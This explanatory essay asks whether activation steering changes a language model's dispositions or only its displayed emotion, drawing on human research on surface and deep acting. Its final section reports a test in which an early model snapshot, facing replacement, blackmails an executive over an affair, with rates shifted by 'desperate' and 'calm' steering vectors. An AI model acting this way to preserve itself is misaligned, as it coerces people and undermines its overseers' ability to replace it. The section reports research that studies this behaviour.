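# Does steering a language model change its dispositions or only the emotion it displays?

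## What steering is, and what it would mean to change a disposition

Steering is any deliberate intervention meant to shift how a language model behaves. A language model is a program that takes text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Researchers and developers steer models to make them refuse dangerous requests, flatter less, or sound calm, desperate or warm. Sociologists and psychologists have long asked whether people whose jobs require them to appear friendly change only the emotion they display (surface acting) or the feeling that produces it (deep acting). Steering a model's emotional tone raises the same question about the model.

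A disposition is a tendency to choose or act in certain ways across a range of situations, whether or not it shows in the wording. Whether steering changes a model's dispositions does not depend on whether the model feels anything. Suppose a coding assistant fakes results when given an impossible deadline, and the company that runs it steers it towards calm. The assistant might then admit that it cannot finish the job, or it might still fake the result and only use gentler language.

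### How activation steering works

Today's language models are mostly transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. At each token the model keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. The numbers in this list at a given layer are activations. They change with every text, unlike the weights, which training sets once and which determine what each layer does with its input. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, write the work of one layer in two steps, where hᵢ is the list at token i:

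h̃ᵢ = hᵢ + Attention(h₁, …, hᵢ)

hᵢ (next layer) = h̃ᵢ + MLP(h̃ᵢ)

Attention brings in information from the current token and earlier ones. The MLP, a small network inside the layer, then works on each token's list separately. After the last layer, the model converts the list into probabilities for the next token. A change to the stream at a middle layer reaches every later layer and, through attention, the tokens that follow.

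Activation steering relies on exactly this. The researcher collects two sets of texts that differ in the property of interest, say calm and desperate ones, runs the model on both, and records the activations at one layer. The difference between the two averages is the steering vector:

v = (mean activation on calm texts) − (mean activation on desperate texts)

Averaging washes out much of what varies from text to text, such as topic and phrasing, and leaves what consistently separates the sets. While the model runs, the researcher adds a scaled copy of the vector to the stream:

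h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the steering. A positive α pushes the model towards the behaviour and a negative one pushes it away (*Sweep Less, Steer More*, 2026). Steering does not change the model's weights.

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) uses a typical set-up. It scales the steering vector to length one and adds it at every token at layer 40, about halfway up the network. The model always picked its most probable token, so any difference between two outputs had to come from the steering strength α. A run with α = 0 measured how much the apparatus alone changed the results.

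The choice of source texts can strongly affect how well steering works. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) kept the method of adding the vector fixed and varied only the activations used to build it. To produce emoji-heavy answers, for example, they built one vector from the last token of a prompt requesting emoji and another from the average over finished answers full of emoji. Across three models and four kinds of task, vectors from the end of the prompt succeeded about 48% of the time and vectors from finished answers about 20%. Activations that record a property of a text are therefore not always a good source for a vector meant to produce that property. This calls for particular caution in emotion work, because recognising desperation in a text and writing a desperate character's next line are different computations.

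### A worked example with a probe

Suppose the residual stream held two numbers instead of several thousand. Two calm texts give the activations (3, 6) and (5, 4), with mean (4, 5). Two desperate texts give (0, 1) and (2, 1), with mean (1, 1). The steering vector is the calm mean minus the desperate mean, v = (3, 4), and its length is √(3² + 4²) = 5.

A probe is a simple readout that estimates, from activations, how strongly they represent a concept. The plainest kind measures how far an activation lies along v:

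p(h) = (3h₁ + 4h₂) / 5

The calm average scores 6.4 on this probe and the desperate average 1.4, so the halfway mark is 3.9. Now the model processes a new message and arrives at h = (2, 1). The probe reads 2.0, which is on the desperate side. With α = 0.5 the steered activation is

h′ = (2, 1) + 0.5 × (3, 4) = (3.5, 3)

and the probe reads 4.5, on the calm side.

The reading rose by 2.5, which is α times the length of v. It would have risen by 2.5 from any starting point, in any model, whatever the model went on to write. A probe along the direction of the intervention mostly measures the intervention itself, so its readings can be circular as evidence. The later layers determine how (3.5, 3) affects the output. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) adds that the effect of a fixed vector on the output also depends on the activation it is added to, so the same vector may have a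 large effect in one context and almost none in another.

### Prompting, activation steering and fine-tuning

Prompting and fine-tuning are more familiar ways to steer. Prompting changes the text that the model receives (for example, by adding "stay calm and take your time"). Fine-tuning continues the model's training on chosen examples, which changes its weights. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov et al., 2026) compares the weights to a landscape and a run of the model to a path across it. In this comparison, fine-tuning reshapes the landscape, prompting moves the starting point, and activation steering deflects the path partway.

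| Way of steering | What it changes | What remains once it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The input text | Nothing, once the text is out of the model's context |
| Activation steering | Activations during a run | The weights are as before; text written under steering still shapes the rest of that conversation |
| Fine-tuning | The weights | The change itself, in every later conversation, until someone retrains the model |

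The middle row needs a qualification. Zhu and Zhu steered models for only one or five tokens, beginning at the last token of the prompt. Across four models and five tasks (refusing harmful requests, sentiment, politeness and two answer formats), this brief steering often kept much of the effect of steering at every token. It even controlled how a model formatted its final answer to a mathematics problem after unsteered reasoning. Zhu and Zhu give two possible explanations. Brief steering may set up an internal state that persists, or it may work through the words already written, because a reply that opens with "Sorry" tends to continue as a refusal whether or not steering produced the "Sorry". Their experiments cannot distinguish between the two. The difference matters a lot for emotion, because in the second case the model is simply continuing a text that already sounds calm.

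How similar are prompting and activation steering underneath? Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat them as two inputs to one sum. On their account a model assigns odds to a concept, such as a persona it might be speaking as, and

log odds after the prompt = log prior odds + log weight of evidence in the prompt

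In this model, examples in the prompt add to the evidence, and steering shifts the prior. The model was fitted to the answers of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open language model, on five sets of persona questions. Its predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit correlated with the real answer probabilities at 0.98. Because the evidence and the prior add together, a small change in either can flip the language model's behaviour when the odds are already near even.

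Predicting yes-or-no answers well does not mean the internal states are alike, though. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove that, under practical assumptions, almost surely no prompt could produce a given steered activation. Prompts are countable, so their activations are scattered points in a continuous space, and a shift from one will practically never land on another. Even a vector chosen to hit such a point misses at the next token. The methods do differ in this way, but exact coincidence is a strict standard. The proof builds on an earlier result that two different prompts almost surely never share an activation, so even "please stay calm" and "stay calm, please" would count as different states. Whether a steered activation has the same effects as a prompted one matters more.

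### Two trivial answers and the real question

Activation steering adds a vector αv to a model's activations and leaves its weights unchanged. By construction, then, it changes what is inside the model, but if "the model" means its weights, it doesn't change the model's dispositions. We learn nothing about emotion from either point. The substantive question is whether the added vector works in the running model as a natural state would, shaping choices across situations as the corresponding unsteered state does.

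An experiment unrelated to emotion shows what clear evidence of a changed disposition would look like. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) trained models to follow a sequence of moves and write down the current state after each one. Part of that state was a single bit that depended on the order of the moves. At one written state, they edited the activations to flip this bit but left the printed token unchanged. The model then applied the next move to the edited state in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in the other, compared with about 2% after comparable random edits. When they substituted a different next move, the result changed to match. The edit had therefore given the model a state to compute from, since the result would not have changed with the move if the edit had only pushed the model toward a particular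 answer.

Nobody has an equally exact rule for what a calm model should do next, but a looser form of the standard still applies. A model that is calm in the relevant sense should respond differently to a failing test and to an insult, in each case as it would if the conversation had made it calm.

### Masks and mimics

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) begins its survey of modern analyses with a conditional: a thing is disposed to do M in circumstances C if and only if it would do M were C to occur. A fragile glass, for example, is one that would break if struck. Most philosophers now think this natural definition fails, for reasons that bear directly on steering.

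A mask blocks the outward manifestation of a disposition without changing the object itself. For example, a fragile glass may survive a blow because it is carefully packed, but it still seems as fragile as ever. A mimic produces the outward manifestation of a disposition in an object that lacks it. The philosopher David Lewis gives the example of a styrofoam dish that makes a distinctive sound when struck. The Hater of Styrofoam lives within earshot and, on hearing the sound, comes and tears the dish apart. The dish would therefore break if struck, even though it is not fragile.

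A surface change to a model's emotion could be either masking or mimicry. In a language model, masking occurs when an internal state continues to influence behaviour while its visible signs are absent. For example, pressure in a task might make a model prone to cheat, and a calm vector might remove the frantic wording but not the tendency to cheat. Mimicry occurs when steering produces the signs of a disposition that the model doesn't have. For example, a desperate vector might fill the output with pleading and capital letters while the model makes the same choices as before. Mimicry can also affect the choices themselves. If the vector happens to raise the probability of the token "yes", the model will "agree" to drastic proposals, and to anything else put to it as a yes-or-no question.

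Some philosophers, including Sungho Choi, defend the simple conditional by arguing that the packed glass is disposed to break only when struck without packing. This disagreement matters little here, because both sides expect the glass to break once someone unpacks it, and the corresponding prediction about a model is the one worth testing. Lewis's reply to the Hater is more useful. He held that a fragile object must break by a direct and standard process, which the Hater's intervention is not. Shih and colleagues apply nearly the same requirement to steering when they insist that a model can reach the same answer without performing the same computation.

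A later proposal suits language models better than the all-or-nothing conditional, since these models give varying answers to the same question. The philosophers David Manley and Ryan Wasserman say that a thing is disposed to do M in circumstances C if it would do M in a suitable proportion of those cases. A disposition then comes in degrees, and a researcher can estimate it as a rate over many varied scenarios. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone still has to decide which cases count and how to weigh them. A researcher who draws every scenario from one story about an impending shutdown has measured something narrower than a disposition to act desperately. Most metaphysicians also accept that dispositions can be "multi-track", with several triggers and several manifestations. A fragile object, for example, can break when twisted as well as when struck. Emotional dispositions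 would surely be multi-track too, and the wording of a reply is only one of their manifestations.

### Passing states and lasting traits

Activation steering could change a model's dispositions even though its effect ends when the vector is removed. Lewis (1997) points out in *Finkish Dispositions* that dispositions come and go, and that we can make them do so. For example, annoyance makes a man irascible and quiet soothes him again, but while he is irascible, he really is disposed to lose his temper.

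Psychologists separate duration from depth with the terms state and trait. *Personas Are Not People* (2026) condenses their models into one line:

Y = τ + s(X) + ε

Here Y is behaviour, τ a person's stable level, s(X) the response to the situation X, and ε noise. In a collection of Reddit posts, *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) attributes only about 27% of the variation in psychological measures to stable differences between people (τ). So a person's current state can strongly affect what they do today without being much help in predicting what they will do next month.

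A vector that is active for one reply could change the model's dispositions for only that reply, while fine-tuning could alter the wording of every future reply without changing the model's choices. The natural states one would compare with a steered state also seem to be brief. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found emotion representations that track whatever emotion is relevant to the text at hand. They found no persistent activity that holds the assistant's mood, though the model can recover it from earlier tokens. A vector added at constant strength to every token is therefore steadier than the natural state it imitates.

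### Three views of what steering does

Sofroniew and colleagues are the main proponents of the first view, that steering changes dispositions. On this view, the vector acts on the same internal emotion representations that normally influence the model's choices, so its choices and tone change together.

The second view is that steering only pushes the model towards certain words or answers, without creating an internal state that later layers use as such. Results from Shih and colleagues are a reason to take this view seriously. They tested steering on present-to-past conversion and English-to-Spanish translation, where the vectors that worked were respectively 77 and 26 times as large as the change a correct prompt makes at the same layer. Vectors scaled down to the size of that change did almost nothing. Neither task involves emotion, so the result is more a warning about steering in general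 than a finding about calm or desperation.

The third view is that the model writes the assistant much as a novelist writes a character, and the steering vector makes it write a different character, whose choices follow from who that new character is. Bigelow and colleagues propose a sum in which the odds on a persona shift, which fits this view well.

The first and third views both predict that steering will change the model's choices, so behaviour in a single scenario will rarely show which of them is right. The second predicts that a choice will change only where the vector happens to favour the words that express it.

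## Surface acting and deep acting in people

The sociologist Arlie Russell Hochschild first distinguished surface acting from deep acting in a 1979 article, *Emotion Work, Feeling Rules, and Social Structure*, and then in *The Managed Heart* (1983), a book about jobs in which the worker's manner is part of what the customer pays for. She called this work emotional labour, meaning managing one's own feelings for a wage so that one's expression and bearing put other people in the right state of mind.

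Hochschild chose to study Delta Airlines because it asked for more emotional labour than its competitors did. She sat in on classes at its training centre for flight attendants in Atlanta, interviewed twenty Delta officials, and talked for three to five hours each with thirty flight attendants from several airlines. She also interviewed five bill collectors, whose job makes the opposite emotional demands. Flight attendants have to make customers feel welcome, while bill collectors sometimes use distrust and anger to make debtors feel small. Written accounts from 261 Berkeley students supplied examples from private life. Hochschild describes the book as a set of illustrated ideas more than an empirical report, and it is a good source of concepts and cases but can't be used to estimate how common they are.

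### Changing the face and changing the feeling

Hochschild's examples of surface acting include a put-on sneer and a controlled sigh. A deep actor works on the feeling and lets the display follow. At Delta, a pilot told one class of trainee flight attendants to really smile, but didn't explain how. An instructor on the annual refresher course taught a method for use with angry passengers. She pretended that something traumatic had happened in the passenger's life, because she had once found out that a man who cursed and threatened her had just lost his son. Attendants could also think of a drunk as a child, or of a demanding passenger as someone afraid of flying, and if this worked they had less anger to hide.

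People often start this work because of a feeling rule, Hochschild's term for a standard about what people should feel, such as that they should be sad at a funeral. One student heard that a close friend had suffered a mental breakdown, noticed that his roommate looked more shaken than he did, and decided he should be more upset. So he tried to picture the friend in the hospital. In paid jobs, employers set many of these rules through training and company manuals.

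Hochschild took deep acting from the Russian director Constantin Stanislavski, whose approach, Method acting, also inspired some AI researchers to compare language models to actors. Stanislavski criticized actors who produce only the outward signs of a feeling. He describes one who played a bored general with perfect diction while watching the audience's reaction out of the corner of his eye. But he also told actors never to try to produce a feeling directly. An actor who needs jealousy, he said, should think about what came before it, and the jealousy will come by itself. The actor can also recall similar moments, or imagine an "as if" situation in details small enough to believe, such as wet eyebrows and soaked shoes rather than a terrible storm.

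Stanislavski's friends once put on white coats at a party, bandaged his eyes and solemnly pretended to operate on him. He knew it was a joke but trembled anyway. Hochschild counts this as deep acting because his fear was real. Deep acting can fail. One student tried to stop herself falling for a man by inventing bad things about him and dwelling on them, but she admitted it didn't work for long.

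### Where in the sequence each strategy acts

Hochschild describes two kinds of effort. The psychologist James Gross supplied a simple sequence that helps to locate where each takes hold:

emotional cue → evaluation → response tendencies (behaviour, experience, bodily arousal) → the response that others see and the person feels

Gross uses the term antecedent-focused regulation for what people do before their emotional response tendencies have fully formed. They may avoid a situation, change it, turn their attention elsewhere, or reappraise it, which means thinking about it differently to change its emotional impact. Response-focused regulation starts once the emotion is under way. The form that matters most here is expressive suppression, in which people hold back the outward signs of the emotion. Gross and John (2003) illustrate reappraisal with an applicant who treats an admissions interview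 as a chance to find out how much she likes the school, and suppression with a card player who keeps a poker face while holding a great hand.

In 2000 the organisational psychologist Alicia Grandey joined the two lines of work. In her model, deep acting is antecedent-focused and works through attention and reappraisal, while surface acting is response-focused. Researchers still use this mapping, for instance in *The impact of emotional labor on turnover intention* (2026). The mapping is imperfect because surface acting includes faking an emotion as well as hiding one, and experiments on suppression cover only the hiding. But the model places each strategy at a point in a causal chain, so researchers can use it to predict what else should change.

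An attendant who simply likes the passengers uses neither strategy, because she doesn't need to regulate her emotions. In 2005 James Diefendorff, Meredith Croyle and Robin Gosserand added genuine expression as a third category, after finding that people's answers about showing naturally felt emotion were distinct from their answers about surface and deep acting. But successful deep acting may produce a state that is hard to tell from a genuine one, because the two differ mainly in how they arose.

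### What suppression does to the feeling

Gross (1998), in *Antecedent- and Response-Focused Emotion Regulation*, compared reappraisal and suppression directly. He showed 120 students a 64-second close-up of an arm amputation. For reappraisal, he asked forty of them to think about the film objectively, in technical terms, so that they would feel nothing. For suppression, he asked another forty to behave so that nobody watching could tell they felt anything. The remaining forty just watched. Four coders, who did not know which instructions each student had received, rated the students' faces and movements on video. Sensors measured activity in the sympathetic nervous system, which readies the body for action, and the students rated their own disgust.

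| | Reappraised | Just watched | Suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible disgust during the film | 0.82 | 2.30 | 0.35 |
| Visible disgust in the minute after | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| Reported disgust | Lower than among those who just watched | (comparison group) | No different from those who just watched |
| Finger pulse amplitude during the film | −2.70 | −3.25 | −6.08 |
| Skin conductance during the film | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.79 |
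| Asked to stop the film | 0 of 40 | 3 of 43 | 4 of 44 |

Apart from the last row, the numbers are average changes from each student's own baseline. A larger fall in finger pulse means more arousal, as does a larger rise in skin conductance. (Gross replaced the seven students who asked to stop, which is why the last row counts more than 120 people.)

The suppressors showed the least emotion on their faces and the most physical arousal, but they reported as much disgust as the people who just watched. Reappraisal lowered both visible and reported disgust. Gross had expected it to lower arousal too, but the reappraisers' physical responses were similar to the watchers'. Heart rate during the film was about the same in all three groups, so suppression did not raise every measure of arousal.

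*Hiding feelings* (1997), an experiment that Gross ran with Robert Levenson, is evidence that keeping a straight face isn't physically arousing in itself. In the experiment, 180 women watched films, and half of them suppressed their expressions. Suppression had clear bodily effects during a sad film and an amusing one, but none during a neutral film, when there was little emotion to hide. The extra arousal could come from the emotion or from the harder job of hiding it, because a neutral film also gives people less expression to hold back.

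The suppressors in the same experiment also reported less amusement, which suggests that suppression doesn't always leave feeling untouched. According to the review *Controlling unwanted memories* (2025), suppression weakens the experience of positive emotion but not of negative emotion. But in *The consequences of effortful emotion regulation when processing distressing material*, people who suppressed while watching a distressing video reported slightly less fear than the other groups. Neither skin conductance nor heart rate differed between groups during the video. The paper suggests that in Gross's work, reappraisal may have lowered arousal, rather than suppression raising it. That can't explain the 1998 result, in which suppressors were more aroused than people who just watched.

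Some of the disagreement may arise because people in different studies try to suppress different things. *Reappraising suppression* distinguishes suppressing the expression of an emotion from suppressing the feeling or the thoughts that go with it. Training people to suppress unwanted thoughts is yet another procedure. Gross's finding is about suppressing expression, so it is the closest match to surface acting.

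Suppression can also affect the other person in a conversation. *Smiling won't make you feel better* describes an experiment in which pairs of women who had never met discussed an upsetting topic. When one of them suppressed her expressions, blood pressure rose in both, and her partner felt less rapport. Gross's 2002 review, *Emotion regulation*, reports that suppression also impairs the suppressor's memory, while reappraisal does not.

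### What surveys of workers add

These experiments last minutes, but people act at work for years, and the evidence on long-run effects comes mostly from surveys. *On the costs and benefits of emotional labor* (Hülsheger and Schewe, 2011) is a meta-analysis of 95 independent studies. Surface acting and the mismatch between felt emotion and the emotion the job requires both correlated with signs of impaired well-being, such as exhaustion (0.39 to 0.48). Both also had small negative correlations with performance (−0.05 to −0.20). Deep acting correlated only weakly with impaired well-being. It correlated positively with emotional performance (0.18), meaning how well workers display the required emotion, and with customer satisfaction (0.37).

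A newer and larger meta-analysis, *Emotional labor and employee outcomes* (Humphrey, 2023), had a similar result. It pooled 175 studies of burnout and job satisfaction and found that emotional labour can harm or benefit employees, depending on which strategy they use.

The strategy seems to matter because a gap between felt and displayed emotion harms workers more than the effort of managing emotion does. Mesmer-Magnus, DeChurch and Wax (2012) classified emotional labour by whether the two emotions match, and across 109 studies only a mismatch was associated with harm. *Investigating the relationship between emotional labor levels, job satisfaction, and burnout* (2025), a survey of nurse academicians that measured all three strategies, fits this fairly well. Burnout was higher with surface acting, lower with genuine expression, and unrelated to deep acting.

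Nearly all of this evidence is self-reported, as Saim and Jiang (2026) point out in *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas*. The same worker reports how often she fakes a smile and how exhausted she is, so a bad month can affect both answers. Questions about deep acting often ask how hard people try to feel the required emotion, not whether they succeed. Exhaustion may also cause surface acting, rather than the other way round. In one study covered by the systematic review *Emotional Labor and Burnout among Teachers*, teachers began to surface act once they felt emotionally exhausted. Gross's experiments are small by comparison, but they are a better guide for designing tests on models because he assigned the strategies at random and measured facial and bodily responses separately from what people said.

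### What each strategy predicts

Deep acting changes how a person evaluates a situation, which is an early step in Gross's sequence, so the later steps should change too. Surface acting leaves the earlier steps unchanged and alters the visible response. The difference should show in responses the actor is not trying to control.

The most familiar of these signs is leakage. A surface actor controls the face or the wording, so the original emotion should show elsewhere, as it did in measurements at the fingertips in Gross's experiment. Deep acting should leave less emotion to leak. But Gross's reappraisers, who felt less disgust, were still as aroused as people who just watched, so leftover arousal does not by itself prove surface acting. A better sign is divergence, where the display falls sharply while the other signs of emotion stay the same or get worse.

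Later choices are a stronger test because emotions affect what we are inclined to do. Hochschild, adapting Freud's idea about anxiety, treats every emotion as a signal that relates what we see to what we expected and shows us what we feel ready to do about it. Deep acting changes that signal, so an attendant who has come to see an angry passenger as a grieving father should be more inclined to bend a small rule for him, even though nobody told her to. If she is only smiling, her anger should still make her unhelpful whenever she can refuse without dropping the smile.

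The change can be for the worse. Gross warns that unrealistic reappraisal might lead someone to overlook hazards at work or a partner's abuse, and to stay when fear would have made them leave.

There is little human evidence on choices, because these experiments measured facial expressions, bodily responses and ratings far more than decisions. The only decision students could make in Gross's experiment was to stop the film. Seven did, and none of them was reappraising. That is what deep acting predicts, but seven people are too few to support a strong conclusion.

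Surface acting is useful only while someone is watching, so the display should stop afterwards and the original feeling should show. A feeling produced by deep acting should outlast the audience, at least for a while. One first-year attendant at World Airways told Hochschild that after a long trip she would giggle, chatter and call friends, unable to shake off "an artificially created elation". But some feelings that people produce in themselves last only as long as they are in the setting. A student who tried to make herself like a priest forty years older than her liked him when they were together, then went home and wrote in her journal that she couldn't stand him.

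The strain of surface acting may persist after the display ends. Finger pulse was still lower among Gross's suppressors in the minute after the film, and *Persona-mediated dissociation* (2026) cites diary studies in which surface acting interfered with recovery after work. A lasting effect is therefore evidence of deep acting only if the new feeling, or the choices that go with it, lasts. Gross's experiment can't show whether the display lasts when no one is watching, because the students knew from the start that they were on video.

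### Where the comparison with models strains

A language model has no pulse to compare with its words, so leakage would have to show up in its activations or in behaviour without emotional tone, such as whether it cheats on a coding task. These measures are less independent of the model's words than a person's pulse is of their smile, because the measures and the words all depend on the same residual stream.

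Exhaustion is the best-documented correlate of surface acting in people, but it has no obvious counterpart in models, whose weights do not change from one conversation to the next. Most of the survey evidence is therefore a poor guide to models.

Surface acting requires a feeling under the display, but a model may have no internal state that would push it towards other choices if the calm wording were not there. Sofroniew and colleagues found that Claude's emotion representations follow the text at hand, with no persistent mood, which suggests that such a state might be present in one passage and gone in the next. If a researcher steers a model towards calm while it writes out a recipe, a lack of leakage means little because, as with the neutral film in *Hiding feelings*, there may have been nothing to leak. The test has to start from a situation that measurably affects the unsteered model,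 such as an impossible deadline.

People also do their own acting, whereas a researcher adds a steering vector from outside. A closer human precedent than the smiling attendant may be a 1964 experiment by the psychologist Richard Lazarus and a colleague, which Gross describes. Students watched a film of a circumcision ritual, some of them with a soundtrack that denied the pain and stressed the joyful side of the event. They had slower heart rates, lower skin conductance and more pleasant moods than students who heard no soundtrack, and nobody had asked them to regulate anything. (By 1998, Gross could find one successful replication and at least one failure.)

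Even this precedent fits prompting better than activation steering. The soundtrack changed how the students understood the film, and telling a model in a prompt that the deadline has moved does something similar. A calm vector adds no information about the deadline, so it may be closer to a direct order to feel calm, which Stanislavski warned his actors against. Only experiments on models can show whether the vector still changes how the model evaluates its situation.

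### Which strategy models choose for a character

Saim and Jiang applied the three categories to language models. They took 500 short accounts of emotional events and had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 add another person to each scene and write three possible responses, one for each category. In one scene, the narrator is being bullied at work while a newer coworker looks on. The surface actor gives a short laugh, but her hands shake against the desk. The deep actor reminds herself that the bullies' words are about their own problems, breathes more slowly and answers in an even voice. In the genuine response, she steps back and says, her voice breaking, that they need to stop.

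Five models then chose among the responses on behalf of 50 fictional characters. Each model chose once with each of two descriptions of every character, one built from viewers' ratings on 40 pairs of adjectives and the other from the model's own in-character answers to a personality questionnaire. The models chose deep acting most often in eight of the ten combinations of model and description. Its share ranged from about 39% to 61%.

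GPT-5.4 preferred deep acting even without a character to play. When it answered 50 of the scenarios with no character, it chose deep acting 68% of the time and surface acting 10%. Adding just a character's name and the work they come from cut deep acting to about 37% and raised surface acting to about 30%. Individual characters could still strongly affect the choice. When GPT-5.4 worked from viewers' ratings, it chose deep acting 98% of the time for Tuvok, the logical officer in *Star Trek: Voyager*, and 91% of the time for Hannibal Lecter.

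Some of the preference probably comes from how the options were worded. Saim and Jiang's instructions required every surface-acting option to include one involuntary slip, such as the shaking hands, while every deep-acting option described a change of feeling that had worked. A model that favours the response with the best outcome would choose deep acting for that reason alone. Saim and Jiang suspect that models avoid surface acting because hiding emotion sounds socially undesirable. The models also chose genuine responses less often for more conscientious characters, whereas earlier studies found that conscientious workers express genuine emotion more.

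The results show which strategy a model chooses for a character, but not how it computes that choice. Each reply was a single letter, and Saim and Jiang leave the mechanism to future work on the models' internals. Choosing deep acting for Hannibal Lecter requires some idea of what Lecter would do, but the model need not change any state of its own.

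## The view that steering changes dispositions

The strongest evidence for this view comes from Anthropic's April 2026 study of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sofroniew and colleagues steered the model with emotion vectors, which are directions in activation space that each track one emotion concept, such as "desperate" or "calm". The steering changed which activities the model preferred, how often it resorted to blackmail and how often it cheated on programming tasks. They describe the model as having functional emotions, meaning patterns of expression and behaviour modelled on human emotion and driven by internal representations of emotion concepts. The term does not imply that the model feels anything.

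A language model first learns by predicting text that people wrote, and knowing about emotions helps it do this. A frustrated customer words a message differently from a satisfied one, and a desperate character in a story makes different choices from a calm one. A model can use a single representation of desperation to predict both words and choices. If Claude works like this, adding that representation to its activations should change what it does as well as how it sounds, as deep acting should in people.

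### Extracting the emotion vectors

Sofroniew and colleagues started from a list of 171 emotion words. They had Claude write one-paragraph stories in which a character experiences each emotion, twelve stories on each of 100 topics, which makes 1,200 per emotion. They then fed the stories back into the model and recorded the residual stream at every layer. Within each story they averaged from the 50th token onwards, since the emotion should be apparent by then. They averaged again over all the stories about one emotion and subtracted the mean across emotions:

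v(desperate) = (mean activation on desperate stories) − (mean activation across the emotions)

The subtraction removes what the stories have in common, including being about people with feelings. It also gives every emotion its own direction, so a researcher can weaken "calm" without adding "desperate". A vector made by subtracting desperate texts from calm ones can only strengthen one emotion by weakening the other.

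Readings along the vectors still sometimes changed with things unrelated to emotion. So the researchers ran the model on emotionally neutral transcripts, found the directions in which its activations varied most (enough of them to cover half the variance), and removed the parts of each emotion vector that lay along those directions. If each activation had only two numbers, and neutral texts varied mainly in the first, this step would turn the vector (3, 4) into (0, 4). The main findings also held without this step.

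The vectors seem to track meaning and not just emotional vocabulary. In one test, a user mentioned taking Tylenol for back pain, and only the number of milligrams changed between versions. As the dose rose to dangerous levels, the "afraid" reading went up and the "calm" reading went down. Another test used eight prompts in which the user's emotion differed from the one a good reply would have. Readings taken just before the reply began correlated at 0.87 with the average reading over its first 20 tokens, compared with 0.59 for readings at the end of the user's message. The model therefore carries information about the emotional content of its reply before it starts writing.

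None of this shows that the vectors influence anything. They come from finished texts, which Ye and colleagues found to be a less effective source for steering, and a vector can track desperation in a story without affecting what the model does next. The researchers had to intervene to find out whether these vectors affect what the model does.

### Steering what the model prefers

The first intervention concerned preferences. Sofroniew and colleagues listed 64 activities, ranging from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people of their savings. They offered Claude two activities at a time as options A and B and compared the probabilities of the tokens "A" and "B" as its answer. They made 4,032 (64 × 63) comparisons, so each pair came up in both orders. They then calculated an Elo score for each activity, the rating used for chess players. Being trusted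 scored 2465, formatting data into tables scored 1374, and the fraud scored 583.

They then asked Claude how it would feel about each activity and measured how active the emotion vectors were on the words describing that activity. Activation of the "blissful" vector correlated with the Elo scores at 0.71, and activation of the "hostile" vector at −0.74.

The researchers added an emotion vector to the tokens describing half of the activities and left the other half unchanged. They applied the vector across the middle layers at a strength of 0.5, meaning that it was half as long as the average activation at each layer. "Blissful" raised the steered activities by 212 Elo points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had been level with another would win about 77% of comparisons after the first change and about 15% after the second. These effects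 are substantial, but neither is close to reversing the model's strongest preferences, since the fraud started almost 1,900 points behind being trusted.

The researchers repeated this with 35 vectors. The more strongly a vector's readings had correlated with preference in the unsteered model, the more adding it changed preferences (r = 0.85). This relationship is better evidence than the size of any single shift, because there would be no reason to expect the effects of an arbitrary push on the answers to match the pattern of the unsteered readings. The researchers added each vector to the descriptions of the activities, not at the point where the model answers, and each activity appeared both as A and as B, so a simple bias towards one letter can't explain the result.

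We may still learn little from this about bliss or hostility in particular. The emotion vectors differ from one another mainly in valence, meaning how pleasant or unpleasant the emotion is. If a single valence axis caused the whole effect, the 35 vectors would show much the same pattern. Sofroniew and colleagues did not try to isolate this axis. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) points out that they were studying emotions rather than valence as such. The link between valence and preference may also vary between models. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, notes that when Anthropic later compared several models, readings on preferred tasks correlated with arousal, the intensity of an emotion, at 0.35 to 0.43, and with valence at −0.14 to 0.22.

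An option can also come to look better to someone without any change in what they want. A diner who hears that the soup is excellent will order it more often, though her tastes haven't changed. The "blissful" vector may have made an activity look better in this way. That would still be more than a change of tone, since reappraisal in people also works by changing how things look to them.

These were also only stated preferences, and evidence about dispositions has to include something the model does. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, summarises tests by the research group Eleos AI in which the model's reports about harmless tasks only weakly predicted which ones it would choose to perform.

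### Blackmail

In Sofroniew and colleagues' blackmail test, an early, unreleased snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant called Alex at a fictional company. It learns from the company's emails that another AI system is about to replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. Without steering, the snapshot blackmailed the executive 22% of the time across a suite of similar scenarios. The released model rarely behaves this way.

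The researchers first followed the "desperate" vector in an unsteered run. It became active when the model read about someone else's desperation, in emails where the executive begged a colleague to keep quiet. It became active again when the model reasoned that it had only seven minutes left, spiked as the model decided on blackmail, and returned to normal when the model went back to writing ordinary emails.

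Steering the model toward "desperate" made blackmail more common, and steering it toward "calm" made it less common. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) gives the rate as 72% with "desperate" raised and "calm" suppressed, and 0% with steering in the opposite direction. By Manley and Wasserman's standard for dispositions, a change this large in the proportion of cases is a change in disposition while the vector is present, at least within this family of scenarios.

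The "desperate" vector probably did more than favour the right words. Blackmail requires recognising that the affair gives the model leverage, working out what to demand and writing the threat. Sofroniew and colleagues also checked which tokens each vector favours when it skips the remaining layers and goes straight to the model's output step. "Desperate" favoured tokens such as "desperate", "urgent" and "bankrupt", which don't amount to a plan for blackmail. Later layers presumably had to combine the added vector with the facts in the emails.

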